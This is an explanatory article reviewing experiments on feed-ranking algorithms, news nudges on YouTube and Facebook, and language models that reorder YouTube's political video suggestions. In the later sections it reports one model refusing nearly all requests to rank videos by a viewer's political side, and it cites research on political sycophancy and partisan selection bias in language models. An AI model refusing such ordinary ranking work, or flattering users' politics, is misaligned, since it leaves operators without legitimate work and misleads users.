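People often assume that platforms must choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. That would be true of a platform on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where it can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. Any change that helped society would then cost the platform money.

Ovadya and Thorburn considered it an open question how far bridging and engagement conflict. Stray and colleagues argue that their results show at least one platform had not reached the point where more of one means less of the other. Under the ranking method "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", people spent about 16% more time on X, became slightly less polarized and reported no measurable decline in their experience. If X's own ranking had already maximized time spent, outside researchers with a browser extension shouldn't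 have been able to increase it.

Stafford speculates that X had gone too far in promoting infuriating posts, so users found the experimental feeds a relief. This explanation fits Twitter users' low ratings of the algorithm's political picks, but not the experiments in which people spent less time on platforms after researchers moved hostile posts down or hid toxic ones. The Uprank ranker also promoted constructive posts and reordered comments, which might explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

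Another possibility is that people moved from one site to another. The extension changed all three feeds at once, and the minutes lost on Facebook were close to the minutes gained on X. Time on Facebook barely fell among people who hadn't used X before the rankers started, and they supplied about two thirds of the data. Most of the loss on Facebook therefore came from people who also used X. If they turned to X because Facebook had become less appealing, X might not gain anything by being the only site to adopt the ranker.

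People could also have switched some of their browsing from phone to computer, which the extension couldn't detect. Time spent also isn't the same as revenue. The rankers left advertisements where they were, but the study didn't measure whether people gave them any attention. The X result is good evidence against assuming that every improvement must reduce engagement, but weaker evidence that a platform could adopt one of these rankers and earn more.

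### How firm is the fall in polarization?

The preregistration lists ten primary outcomes but doesn't specify a correction for testing so many. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5% cutoff is about 40%. The simplest correction divides the cutoff by ten, to 0.5%. The fall in the experience index meets this stricter cutoff, with a p-value of roughly 0.2%, but the fall in polarization, at about 2%, doesn't. By this standard, the evidence that the rankers made people's experience worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

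That correction is strict, and polarization was always central to the project. The researchers are also encouraged that all five polarization estimates were negative. But all five treatment groups were compared with the same control group. If the control group became a little more polarized by chance, every ranker would appear to reduce polarization. With a control group twice the size of each treatment group and no real effects, all five estimates would be negative about 11% of the time.

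The study was also small for effects of this size. Stray and colleagues originally planned for about 1,500 people per group, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing people with their own earlier answers made the results more precise, but an individual ranker still needed an effect of about 0.033 to reach significance. Rankers that reach such a threshold tend to be ones whose effects were overestimated by chance. The effects of −0.042 and −0.044 are therefore probably exaggerated, and the researchers say they can't tell which ranker worked best.

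About 17,100 people installed the extension, 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. Recruitment cost more than $400,000. Dropout in the first two weeks can't have biased the comparison between groups, because everyone had an ordinary feed during that time. After that, people in the treatment and control groups answered surveys at almost the same rate, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups. The results may still not apply to people who would never keep such an extension.

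Participants had to use Chrome and do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and 62% were Democrats. This imbalance seems to matter less for polarization than for the other results, because the estimated fall in polarization was similar in both parties (0.032 standard deviations for Republicans and 0.026 for Democrats).

The surveys also cover less than six months of changed feeds. When the last survey began, the Uprank rankers had run for about 18 weeks, and the other three for about 14 weeks on X and Reddit and less than 12 on Facebook. The estimates include the survey before the election, when those three rankers had been changing Facebook for as little as eight days. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so some people may still have been adjusting when they took the last survey.

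### If everyone had these feeds

The announcement gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing. Participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds, and people who become less polarized share posts that are less polarizing. Journalists, politicians and other prolific posters might write differently if constructive posts reached more people.

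The first reason is strong because the average participant spent less than ten minutes a day on the three platforms through the extension. A ranker that also worked on phones would change far more of what they saw, but it might magnify the drawbacks, including the worse experience and the time lost on Facebook.

The effect on people who write posts is harder to predict. Some might become more constructive, while others might learn which phrases score well with the classifier and attack their opponents in a compassionate tone. A platform that used Diverse Approval for everyone could also discourage people from writing about divisive issues. Like the Facebook demotion study, this experiment couldn't measure such reactions.

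The announcement also argues that an algorithm's effects last. One-off treatments, such as watching a video or talking to someone from the other party, narrow the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect fades. A platform can keep a ranker running indefinitely, which would plausibly sustain the effect. The announcement goes further and calls the effects "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment didn't test whether they would last after users returned to ordinary feeds, and its main estimate combines the two later surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect was growing.

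Some of the researchers are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. People could then use the rankers on phones, without an extension. Researchers could also see whether people keep using such a feed when they are free to leave it, though those who choose one may already want a calmer or more varied feed than most users do.

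## Changing what the recommender learns from

The Add News ranker put news articles directly into people's feeds. Another way to show people more news is to change the record of what they have watched, read or followed, and let the platform's own recommender recommend from that.

A recommender given a new input can draw on everything the platform holds, which a browser extension that reorders a feed cannot do. The record the recommender learns from is also tied to the person's account, so the change should carry over to their phone and remain after they stop using the extension.

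The drawback is less control over the recommendations. With maximal marginal relevance, an operator can calculate which article will fill the second slot, but someone who adds ten videos to a watch history can only find out what changed by reloading the homepage. The user's own clicks also keep adding to that history, so the effect may fade if they ignore the new items, or grow larger than anyone intended if they click on them.

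### Automated accounts on YouTube

CenterTube, a tool described in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), plays extra videos on a user's account to balance the politics of their YouTube homepage. It gives each video on the homepage a slant from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and its aim is an average of zero. The researchers couldn't see YouTube's code, so the program learned by trial and error on automated accounts. At each step it played a left, centre or right video, reloaded the homepage and checked how far the average was from zero. (A homepage with five videos at −1 and five at 1 would get a perfect score, as would one with ten videos at 0.)

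The table shows what YouTube recommended to accounts that had watched 100 videos from one side, before and after CenterTube played another 100.

| | Left videos | Centre videos | Right videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning accounts, before | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Left-leaning accounts, after | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Right-leaning accounts, before | 24% | 32% | 45% |
| Right-leaning accounts, after | 29% | 28% | 42% |

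Doubling the watch history changed the left-leaning homepages a good deal and the right-leaning ones only slightly. After the first 25 extra videos, the right-leaning accounts got slightly more right-wing recommendations. The same added videos produced the opposite pattern in the suggestions YouTube showed beside the video playing, where one-sided exposure fell clearly for right-leaning accounts, from 0.66 to 0.51 on the researchers' measure, and hardly at all for left-leaning ones.

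Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, wanted people to see more news of any kind, as well as a better political balance. They chose 39 outlets that the rating company Ad Fontes Media scores as reliable and not strongly partisan, and tested how many of the outlets' videos an extension would have to play to achieve this.

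The experiment used 8,600 automated accounts, which replayed the real watch histories of 215 American adults. The histories were short, with a median of 51 videos. Adding one news video to a history raised the news share of recommendations to 1.27 times its earlier level, adding five raised it to 1.54 times, and adding twenty raised it to 2.9 times. The largest increase, to 5.3 times, came when the number of added videos was 80% of the length of the history, and the increase was smaller at 90%.

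Real users keep watching other videos, which dilutes the effect of the ones an extension adds. The researchers therefore chose to play one added video every ten minutes, which raised news recommendations to as much as 1.49 times the level without added videos.

### A month with real viewers

Automated accounts can show what YouTube recommends but not what people would choose to watch. Between November 2022 and January 2023, Yu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 2,142 Americans who used YouTube more than once a week. In the first week, a Chrome extension only recorded what happened. In weeks two and three, it played news videos in a background tab for one group, with a quarter from left-leaning channels, half from centrist ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section. The extension changed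 nothing on YouTube for the control group. In the fourth week, it went back to only recording.

The main analysis covers the 1,188 people who watched enough videos, including 430 in the background-video group and 336 in the control group. The table shows news as a share of the background-video group's recommendations and viewing.

| | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 (videos playing) | Week 4 (videos stopped) |
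| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the control group, news stayed at about 8% of recommendations and 4% of viewing through the first three weeks. The banner had no detectable effect on viewing. Only about one in eight people who saw it clicked the button, and most participants already agreed that following the news was important.

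The effect on recommendations lasted for at least a week after the extension stopped playing videos, which a re-ranking extension can't match.

The viewing figures are harder to interpret. News viewing fell by half in week 4 even though YouTube was recommending as much news as before. Yu and colleagues note that for most participants this week fell at Christmas or New Year, when there is less news and people may want it less. But recommendations alone don't seem to explain the earlier jump in news viewing either, based on their estimates. When the news share of recommendations rose by one percentage point, the news share of viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day. At that rate, the increase in recommendations would add about 1.4 points to the next day's viewing. Such effects can build up over time, but the actual increase was 14 points.

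The extension played videos and logged viewing in the same browser, so any background plays it counted by mistake would inflate the figures in the middle column. Week 4 is therefore the more reliable measure of what people chose to watch. That week, the background-video group watched 0.25 more news videos per day of use than the control group, or about one extra every four days of use. During the two weeks of background videos, the difference was one a day.

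Political videos from non-news channels, such as those by vloggers and celebrities, did not become more common in people's recommendations or viewing. On the automated accounts, these videos had increased by up to 1.63 times with the same ten-minute schedule. YouTube has probably changed its recommender since these tests, so the sizes of all these effects may be different now.

### More balance or just more news?

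Yu and colleagues also estimated the slant of each news or political video from the politics of the people who shared it on Twitter. The next table compares week 1 with week 4 for the two conservative groups, whose viewing changed most clearly. Positive numbers mean a right-leaning slant.

| | Recommended, week 1 | Recommended, week 4 | Watched, week 1 | Watched, week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
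| Conservatives | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Very conservative people | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Recommendations to very liberal people moved toward the centre too, from −0.13 to −0.02. In nearly every group, what people watched was still more one-sided than what YouTube recommended.

A user's average slant can move closer to zero without the user seeing any of the other side's arguments. Suppose a conservative watches ten political videos with an average slant of 0.56, then adds nine neutral news reports. The average falls to 0.29, almost the change in the table, yet this person still watches all the original videos and nothing from the left. Half of the videos the extension played came from centrist channels, so neutral videos may well account for some of the shift. Yu and colleagues describe the new recommendations as diverse and cross-cutting, but the averages can't show whether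 they included more videos from the other side or just more neutral ones.

These are also before-and-after comparisons, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with the control group. The first week fell close to the American midterm elections for some participants and the last near the holidays. The mix of political videos may have changed in between. Fewer people were active in week 4.

### Attitudes and time on YouTube

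At the end of the third week, Yu and colleagues asked participants about political participation, the accuracy of true and false claims, affective polarization and support for democratic norms. Watching more news had no detectable effect on any of them. The analysis related people's answers to how much news they had watched, which was partly their own choice, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. Even a direct comparison of 430 people with 336 would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

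Two weeks of slightly more news may be too little to change anyone's politics. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested the opposite kind of change in experiments with YouTube-style recommendations and also found little effect on polarization.

The extra news didn't reduce YouTube use. The background-video group used YouTube on 0.57 more days than the control group during the two treatment weeks, and neither treatment reduced the number of videos watched or the time spent. Yu and colleagues conclude that a platform could make a similar change without losing engagement. They don't report whether people liked their recommendations more or less.

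### Subscriptions to the other side's news

A more open way to change a recommender's input is to ask users to change it themselves. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) tested this on Facebook by offering people subscriptions to news outlets. This experiment dealt with viewpoint much more directly than the YouTube experiment because the outlets had a clear political slant, although it classified outlets, not individual articles.

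In February and March 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. At the end, a random third saw buttons to follow four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*, and another third saw buttons to follow four conservative ones, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*. The rest saw no buttons. Following the outlets was optional and unpaid. Facebook's ranking then determined which of the outlets' posts people saw.

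Among people offered outlets from their own side, 59% subscribed to at least one, compared with 48% of those offered outlets from the other side. The 48% is high for a free choice, perhaps partly because Levy told participants that subscribing could expose them to new perspectives.

About 1,800 people also installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds and the news sites they visited. The table shows averages over the two weeks after the offer for the four outlets that each person was or could have been offered.

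| | Own side's outlets | Other side's outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra posts seen in the feed | 64 | 31 |
| Visits to the outlets' websites without the offer | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| Extra visits because of the offer | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Thirty-one posts is only about two a day, and people saw more than 2,300 posts in their feeds over the two weeks. Even so, visits to the other side's sites rose by 79%. If visits to the four outlets on people's own side stayed the same, the other side's share of visits to all eight outlets rose from 11% to 19%. People also shared more posts from the other side, many of them without comment. The effect on the slant of people's news shrank over the first six weeks but was still detectable after twelve.

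As one would expect from Braghieri and colleagues' findings, many of Levy's participants read whatever news had become easy to reach, and they didn't offset it by getting the rest of their news from their own side.

### A small drop in hostility

About two months after the offer, 17,635 people answered a second survey. Affective polarization was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered the other side's outlets than among those offered their own side's, including those who declined the offer. Levy estimates a difference of 0.06 for those who subscribed. On the feeling thermometers, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller across everyone offered outlets and 0.96 degrees smaller among subscribers.

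Both groups had received an offer, so the result alone doesn't show that news from the other side reduces hostility below its usual level. Comparisons with the control group suggest that it does. But 49% of the control group answered the second survey, compared with 46% of each treatment group, and Levy couldn't rule out zero effect after allowing for the largest bias this difference could cause.

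People's opinions on issues and politicians didn't change, and the difference in opinions between those offered conservative outlets and those offered liberal ones was 0.005 standard deviations. Levy thinks people may have come to understand why the other party holds its views without finding the arguments important enough to adopt. The largest change was on a question about how hard people found it to see things from each party's point of view, which supports this explanation, though Levy didn't test it directly.

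The YouTube study couldn't have detected effects this small. Its null result on polarization and Levy's slight improvement are therefore compatible.

### How much Facebook held back

People offered the other side's outlets saw about half as many extra posts as people offered their own side's. To find out why, Levy broke exposure into three parts:

posts seen = number of outlets subscribed to × each outlet's share of the feed × total posts seen

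In a made-up example, two people each subscribe to two outlets and see 2,000 posts. Each outlet makes up 1.5% of the first person's feed but only 1% of the second's, so the first person sees 60 posts from their outlets and the second sees 40. The ranking accounts for the difference, since both people subscribe to the same number of outlets and scroll through the same number of posts.

Subscribing to an outlet only makes its articles eligible to appear. In the experiment, the ranking was the largest of the three factors, accounting for about 40% of the gap. The rest came from people subscribing to fewer of the other side's outlets, seeing fewer Facebook posts overall, and combinations of these factors.

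Facebook's ranking used signals such as past clicks, and its part in the gap grew slightly over time, as it would if people were skipping the new posts. Levy doesn't claim that Facebook set out to hide opposing views, and the control group's feeds were no more one-sided than the pages they had chosen to follow. Perhaps people who follow an opposing outlet on their own initiative are more likely to read its posts, so the ranking pushes them down less.

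The fall in Facebook use may be a loss of engagement, but the evidence is weak because the fall was significant only at the 10% level. If the fall is real, a platform that ranks for engagement has a reason to show fewer posts from the other side, even to people who have asked for them.

### Extending a reader's profile

A news site can change the input more directly because it holds the reader's profile. *Improving selection diversity using hybrid graph-based news recommenders* (Vercoutere, Joris and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that adds to the profile before the recommender uses it. The program follows links between related subjects to move the reader step by step toward topics they haven't read about. A football fan's profile might gain stadium building, for example, and then city budgets. If the program jumped straight to city budgets, the recommender would be less likely to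 find articles that the fan would open.

Vercoutere and colleagues ran an online experiment with 338 people that concerned the diversity of topics, not viewpoints. They found that both the recommended lists and the articles people selected became significantly more varied, while accuracy hardly changed. They also report that recommenders of this kind can increase satisfaction.

### Consent and the false record

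Levy's participants could see what they were agreeing to. They chose whether to subscribe and could unsubscribe at any time, though few had done so after two weeks. But even this kind of consent weakens as people forget what they chose. Two months later, only 40% of those offered outlets said they remembered whether they had subscribed and to which pages, although many misunderstood the question.

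Yu and colleagues' participants gave informed consent and received an explanation afterwards, and the extension removed itself after four weeks. But users can't see the method working, so it would be much harder to justify if a company or government used it without asking them. Yu and colleagues accept that their aim rests on a contestable idea of what citizens should watch. They argue that making reliable news easier to find isn't controversial as long as nobody bans or demotes other news. But homepage space is limited, so raising news from 8% to 16% of recommendations displaced other videos, which some people would object to losing.

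The method can also leave an account's history with dozens of news videos that its owner never watched, and YouTube would keep treating them as signs of interest after the experiment. Some came from channels that lean left or right, so YouTube could draw wrong conclusions about the owner's politics.

Some people want to hide their interests from YouTube. In *A Utility-Preserving Obfuscation Approach for YouTube Recommendations*, Zhang, Askari and colleagues (2022) built a tool that does this by playing fake videos. The fake plays also bring in unwanted recommendations, so a second program, which knows the person's real history, estimates the mix of topics YouTube would otherwise have recommended and supplies videos to match. By the researchers' measures, the first program could distort recommendations by up to 87%, and the second could recover up to 90% of the original ones. A tool for balancing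 viewpoints could likewise keep a private copy of the real history and use it to remove irrelevant suggestions.

A simpler remedy is to delete the added videos from the watch history. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of election misinformation on YouTube, used an extension that played videos on volunteers' accounts and erased them from the history every few days. YouTube says that erased videos no longer affect recommendations, so erasing the added news videos should end their influence, except through any news that people have since watched for themselves.

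Deleting the fake plays may not undo every effect on other people. Many recommenders suggest what similar users have watched, so a fake play on one account can influence what appears on another. This would hardly matter with 430 accounts, but it could with millions, and the owners of the other accounts would not have agreed to it. A news site that extends profiles itself can avoid the problem by adding topics to a temporary copy of each profile and training its recommender only on what readers opened.

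## A language model that reorders YouTube's suggestions

An operator can give a language model a list of suggested videos, a description of what the viewer has been watching and an instruction such as "include different political views", and the model returns the list in a new order. This is a more direct way to balance recommendations than adding news videos to the viewer's watch history, because the operator can state the goal in plain words, while YouTube can't determine why the videos were added.

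Ghasemian and colleagues tested this kind of layer on political videos in YouTube's sidebar. In one prompt, they asked the model only for relevance to the viewer. In the other, they also asked for a range of viewpoints and less conspiratorial or extreme content. The second prompt clearly moved conspiratorial and extreme videos down the lists. Whether it made the lists more diverse or less relevant depends on what they are compared with.

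### A balancing rule in plain words

A prompt of a sentence or two replaces the λ and the similarity measure used in maximal marginal relevance. This is convenient for viewpoints, which are hard to capture with a similarity measure, but it makes the new order harder to predict.

In *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models*, Carraro and Bridge (2024) used eight prompts to ask ChatGPT and other models of the time to diversify lists of anime and books. The models did better than random reshuffling but worse than maximal marginal relevance and similar rules. Language models have improved considerably since then.

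With the personalizing prompt, Ghasemian and colleagues instructed the model to rank videos by how well they matched the viewer's recent history. The balancing prompt kept that instruction and added two more, to include liberal, centrist and conservative perspectives where possible and not to promote conspiracy theories, extremism or well-known misinformation.

The addition about harmful videos is stronger than the one about diversity. The model was instructed to put harmful videos near the end even if they seemed related to the viewer's interests. It was to favour a mix of viewpoints only "among similarly relevant videos", which makes diversity little more than a tie-breaker.

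### Where the lists came from

Nielsen, a media measurement company, records which web pages a panel of Americans visits on desktop computers. Its data include the YouTube videos people watched but not the ones YouTube suggested. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts that replayed real viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022 and recorded up to 30 sidebar suggestions after each video.

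For the re-ranking study, the researchers cut these histories into overlapping sessions of 11 videos. The first ten served as the viewer's history, and the 11th was the one they watched next. The suggestions recorded after the tenth video formed the candidate list. The researchers kept only sessions in which the 11th video, at least five of the first ten and at least five of the suggestions were about politics or society.

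That left 9,848 sessions from 97 people. Neighbouring sessions can share nine of their ten history videos, so the number of people is a better guide to how much evidence there is. (The study's confidence intervals allow for this.)

Three language models reordered the lists: GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model; GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer one; and Qwen3.8, a Chinese model that anyone can download. They used each video's title and a summary of up to 150 words. The summaries covered only about the first 10 to 12 minutes of each video, while the average video lasted 31 minutes.

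The researchers also tried a method without written instructions. It turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), as BERT did on NU.nl, and ranks suggestions by how close they are to the average of the viewer's recent videos, giving the latest ones more weight.

### Scoring the order

The study's main score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a target video ranks above a randomly chosen video that isn't a target. A random order scores 0.5 on average. With one target in a list of 30, ranking it first scores 1, ranking it tenth scores 20/29, or 0.69, and ranking it last scores 0.

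The researchers calculated the AUC for four kinds of target:

- Semantic AUC uses the suggestion whose content is most similar to the video the person watched next.
- Topical AUC uses suggestions on the main topic of the person's history.
- Problematic AUC uses suggestions labelled conspiratorial or extreme.
- Congenial AUC uses suggestions from the person's own political side.

The first two measure relevance, so higher is better. A lower problematic AUC means fewer conspiratorial or extreme videos near the top, and a lower congenial AUC means fewer videos from the viewer's own side near the top.

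To measure ideological spread, GPT-4o-mini scored each video from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), which matched human ratings closely. The researchers divided the scale into five groups and calculated the entropy of the first ten videos in each list. For each group with any videos in the list, the program computes

−share × log₂(share)

and adds up the results. Ten videos from one group score 0, an even split between two groups scores 1, and two videos from each group score 2.32, the maximum. Entropy ignores how far apart the groups are. Five right-leaning and five strongly right-leaning videos get the same score as five from each extreme.

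### Results for right-leaning viewers

The main analysis covers 5,965 sessions from 76 people, in which the recent viewing leaned right.

| | Semantic AUC | Problematic AUC | Congenial AUC | Entropy of top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube's own order | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| Embeddings | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.29 |
| Personalizing prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.35 |
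| Personalizing prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Personalizing prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Balancing prompt, GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 1.56 |
| Balancing prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.55 |
| Balancing prompt, Qwen3.8 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 1.43 |

The personalizing prompt made the lists more relevant with all three models. On average, YouTube put the semantic target between 15th and 16th place, and the models moved it up to between 11th and 13th.

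It also made the lists more one-sided, lowering their entropy by 0.17 to 0.26, depending on the model. A top ten with five right-leaning, three strongly right-leaning and two centrist videos has an entropy of 1.49. Replacing one of the right-leaning videos with a left-leaning one raises it by 0.36, so the drop was equivalent to reversing such a replacement in roughly half to three quarters of the lists.

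With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8, personalization also moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up. Counting higher places more heavily, these videos made up about 20% of YouTube's own top five and 35% of each model's. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no significant increase, perhaps because of restrictions OpenAI had built into it. In a separate test, it refused 590 of 600 requests to rank videos by the viewer's political side.

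The balancing prompt cut this share to between 10% and 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a conspiratorial or extreme video above an ordinary one only about a quarter of the time.

### The cost depends on the comparison

The next table compares the balancing prompt with two baselines. Each range covers the three models.

| | Change from the personalizing prompt | Change from YouTube's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
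| Semantic AUC | −0.07 to −0.09 | +0.01 to +0.05 |
| Entropy of top ten | +0.13 to +0.21 | −0.05 to +0.05 (none significant) |
| Problematic AUC | −0.18 to −0.33 | −0.06 to −0.24 |

The balancing prompt produced more diverse but less relevant lists than the personalizing prompt, with the semantic target falling by two or three places. Its lists were no less relevant than YouTube's order, but ideological diversity didn't increase significantly with any model. Entropy rose slightly with the two OpenAI models and fell slightly with Qwen3.8. Neither comparison shows that the prompt increased diversity without reducing relevance.

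A study of 76 people could miss a small change in diversity, but a gain of 0.05 would mean swapping one left-leaning video into about one list in seven.

The balancing prompt did, however, put videos from the viewer's own side slightly lower than YouTube did, as measured by the congenial AUC. The instruction about viewpoints may not be the cause, because most of the videos labelled conspiratorial or extreme leaned right. Moving them down a right-leaning viewer's list would lower the congenial AUC even if the model ignored that instruction.

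The weak wording about diversity may explain why diversity didn't increase. YouTube's order was also hard to improve on, because its AUCs were all close to 0.5, which means that by these measures its top ten resembled a random draw from the 30 candidates. To get a wider spread than a random draw, a layer has to favour whichever groups are rare in the list, and using diversity only as a tie-breaker may not be enough.

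A site deciding whether to add a layer should compare it with the order it already uses. For a site that has already decided to let a language model rank its videos, the comparison with the unconstrained model matters more, because it shows what the site loses by adding the extra instructions. Ghasemian and colleagues similarly argue that a site would give up only the additional personalization an unconstrained model could provide, and that a better prompt could probably reduce this loss.

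That seems reasonable for demoting conspiratorial and extreme videos, which worked relative to both baselines. It is less convincing for viewpoint diversity. A prompt strong enough to make lists more diverse than YouTube's might reduce relevance further, and this study doesn't show by how much. The two extra instructions were always used together, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from each.

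The balancing prompt's drop in semantic AUC could look even larger when compared with ranking by embeddings. That simple program uses no instructions and scored 0.69, 0.14 to 0.18 higher than the balancing prompt.

In *Beyond Relevance*, Amazon researchers Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had language models reorder an ordinary recommender's lists for both relevance and variety in genres or product categories. On Prime Video, one standard measure of relevance rose by 66–71%, and a measure of genre variety rose by 12–14%. But the researchers didn't test a prompt without the instructions about variety, so relevance might have risen even more without them. One of the models took about 30 seconds per user, which is far too slow for a sidebar that has to load with the page.

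### Is YouTube's order a fair baseline?

The next video a user watched was rarely among YouTube's suggestions, so the researchers usually substituted the most similar suggestion. On this measure, a semantic AUC of 0.50 makes YouTube look as though it wasn't personalizing. But in 106 sessions the next video was on the list, so the researchers could check how each method ranked it.

| | AUC for the video actually watched | AUC for the most similar other suggestion |
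| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube's own order | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Embeddings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Personalizing prompt | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Balancing prompt | 0.59 | 0.54 |

YouTube ranked the video that people went on to watch well above chance, but it did not do the same for a video with similar content. It presumably uses information other than content, such as a video's popularity or how recent it is. The balancing prompt put the watched video about three places lower than YouTube did, which suggests that balancing may make the ranking match people's actual choices less well, even compared with YouTube's order.

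The evidence is weak, because these sessions come from only 18 people and the confidence intervals overlap. These sessions also favour YouTube, because people are more likely to watch what a site puts near the top, and because the watched video had to still be among YouTube's suggestions when the automated account replayed the session.

YouTube may also have been steering these viewers toward the centre already. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that following YouTube's suggestions led automated accounts to less partisan videos than continuing to copy a real viewer's choices did. The difference was greatest for heavy viewers of far-right videos. If YouTube's ranking already moderates what people watch, a balancing layer would make less difference.

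*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that users' behaviour is the main cause of the mild echo chambers it found. But it reports that YouTube favours videos similar to the one playing, which seems to conflict with suggestions appearing in an order unrelated to their content. Both could be true if YouTube uses similarity to choose the 30 suggestions and other signals to order them.

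### Topic or political side?

The personalizing prompt didn't mention politics, yet all three models ranked videos from the viewer's own side higher. Ghasemian and colleagues built artificial sessions to test whether the models were matching the viewer's politics or just the topics the viewer watched.

In one experiment, every video in a session was about the same topic, so only the political slant varied. The models still tended to put videos from the viewer's side first. When the viewer's history contained only strongly conservative videos about abortion, Qwen3.8's first suggestion averaged about 70 on the 100-point ideology scale and its 20th about 30. GPT-4o-mini's suggestions showed a smaller drop, from 58 to 46.

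Another experiment tested whether the models ranked videos by topic or by political side. For a history of strongly conservative videos about abortion, for example, the candidates were strongly liberal videos about abortion and strongly conservative videos about immigration or elections. The table gives the topical AUC for strongly conservative histories. A value above 0.5 means that the model tended to rank videos on the same topic but the opposite side above videos on the same side but a different topic.

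| Topic of the history | Abortion | Immigration | Elections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

For abortion and immigration, a video's topic affected the ranking more than whether it took the viewer's side. A model that personalizes can therefore rank an opposing argument highly if the list has no videos on the same subject that agree with the viewer. For elections, all three models leaned toward the viewer's side over topic. With strongly liberal histories, only GPT-4o-mini clearly did this. GPT-5.6 Sol favored topic, and Qwen3.8 weighted the two almost equally.

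Ghasemian and colleagues suggest that elections are the exception because videos about them also discuss the economy, abortion and immigration, which makes the topic less distinct. But by the embedding measure, election videos were just as distinct as immigration videos. For both topics, opposing videos on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.54 to the history, compared with 0.35 for friendly videos on other topics. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment shows which cue a model follows but doesn't explain why.

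Even explicit instructions didn't fully control the order. Another prompt instructed the models to rank videos with a similar viewpoint on other topics above videos with an opposing viewpoint on the same topic. GPT-4o-mini followed this order for immigration and elections but still put topic first for abortion. An operator can predict how changing λ will affect every list, but has to test a prompt change on each subject.

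Language models can also match a user's politics outside ranking. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a language model's political stance can change when users reveal their opinions or identity.

### Prompts that don't mention politics

A language model can also favour some political content when it knows nothing about the reader. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pick ten of 100 social media posts. When the prompt was only "Rank these posts", the models picked posts with above-average polarization scores. The effect was weaker when the models were asked for engaging posts.

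Those scores may partly reflect whether a post is about the news. The average polarization scores on X, Bluesky and Reddit were 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82, almost the same as the proportion of posts about news and social issues (45%, 78% and 82%). A model that ranks news above posts about everyday life could therefore appear to promote polarizing content.

The models also favoured left-leaning authors on X, though they saw only the text of the posts. Averaged over all models and prompts, these authors' share of the selected posts was 9 percentage points higher than their share of the candidates. The share of right-leaning authors, the largest group among the candidates, fell by about 4 points. A balancing layer with the same bias would appear to add diversity to a conservative's list but could make a liberal's list narrower.

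Unfortunately, Ghasemian and colleagues could conclude little about left-leaning viewers. They had 1,703 left-leaning sessions, and the 483 strongly left-leaning ones came from nine people. The imbalance comes from the earlier study, which deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos. In one of its two experiments, 93 of the 125 viewing histories came from a far-right group that made up about 1% of histories overall.

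### Similarity is not satisfaction

Nobody watched or rated the reordered lists, so the study has no data on engagement or satisfaction. It uses a suggestion chosen for its similarity to the next video watched as a stand-in for that video, and the match was often loose. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the stand-in's average similarity to the next video was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a random suggestion. In about one session in six, more than a day also passed between the tenth video and the next one. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when the researchers counted only sessions with a gap of a minute or less, and when they used other content-based ways of choosing the stand-in.

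A more basic problem is that the test can count a good suggestion as a mistake, as Ziegler and colleagues' test on past book ratings could. It counts any video from the other side as a mistake if it doesn't resemble what the person watched next, so part of the measured loss of accuracy from balancing may come from the choice of target.

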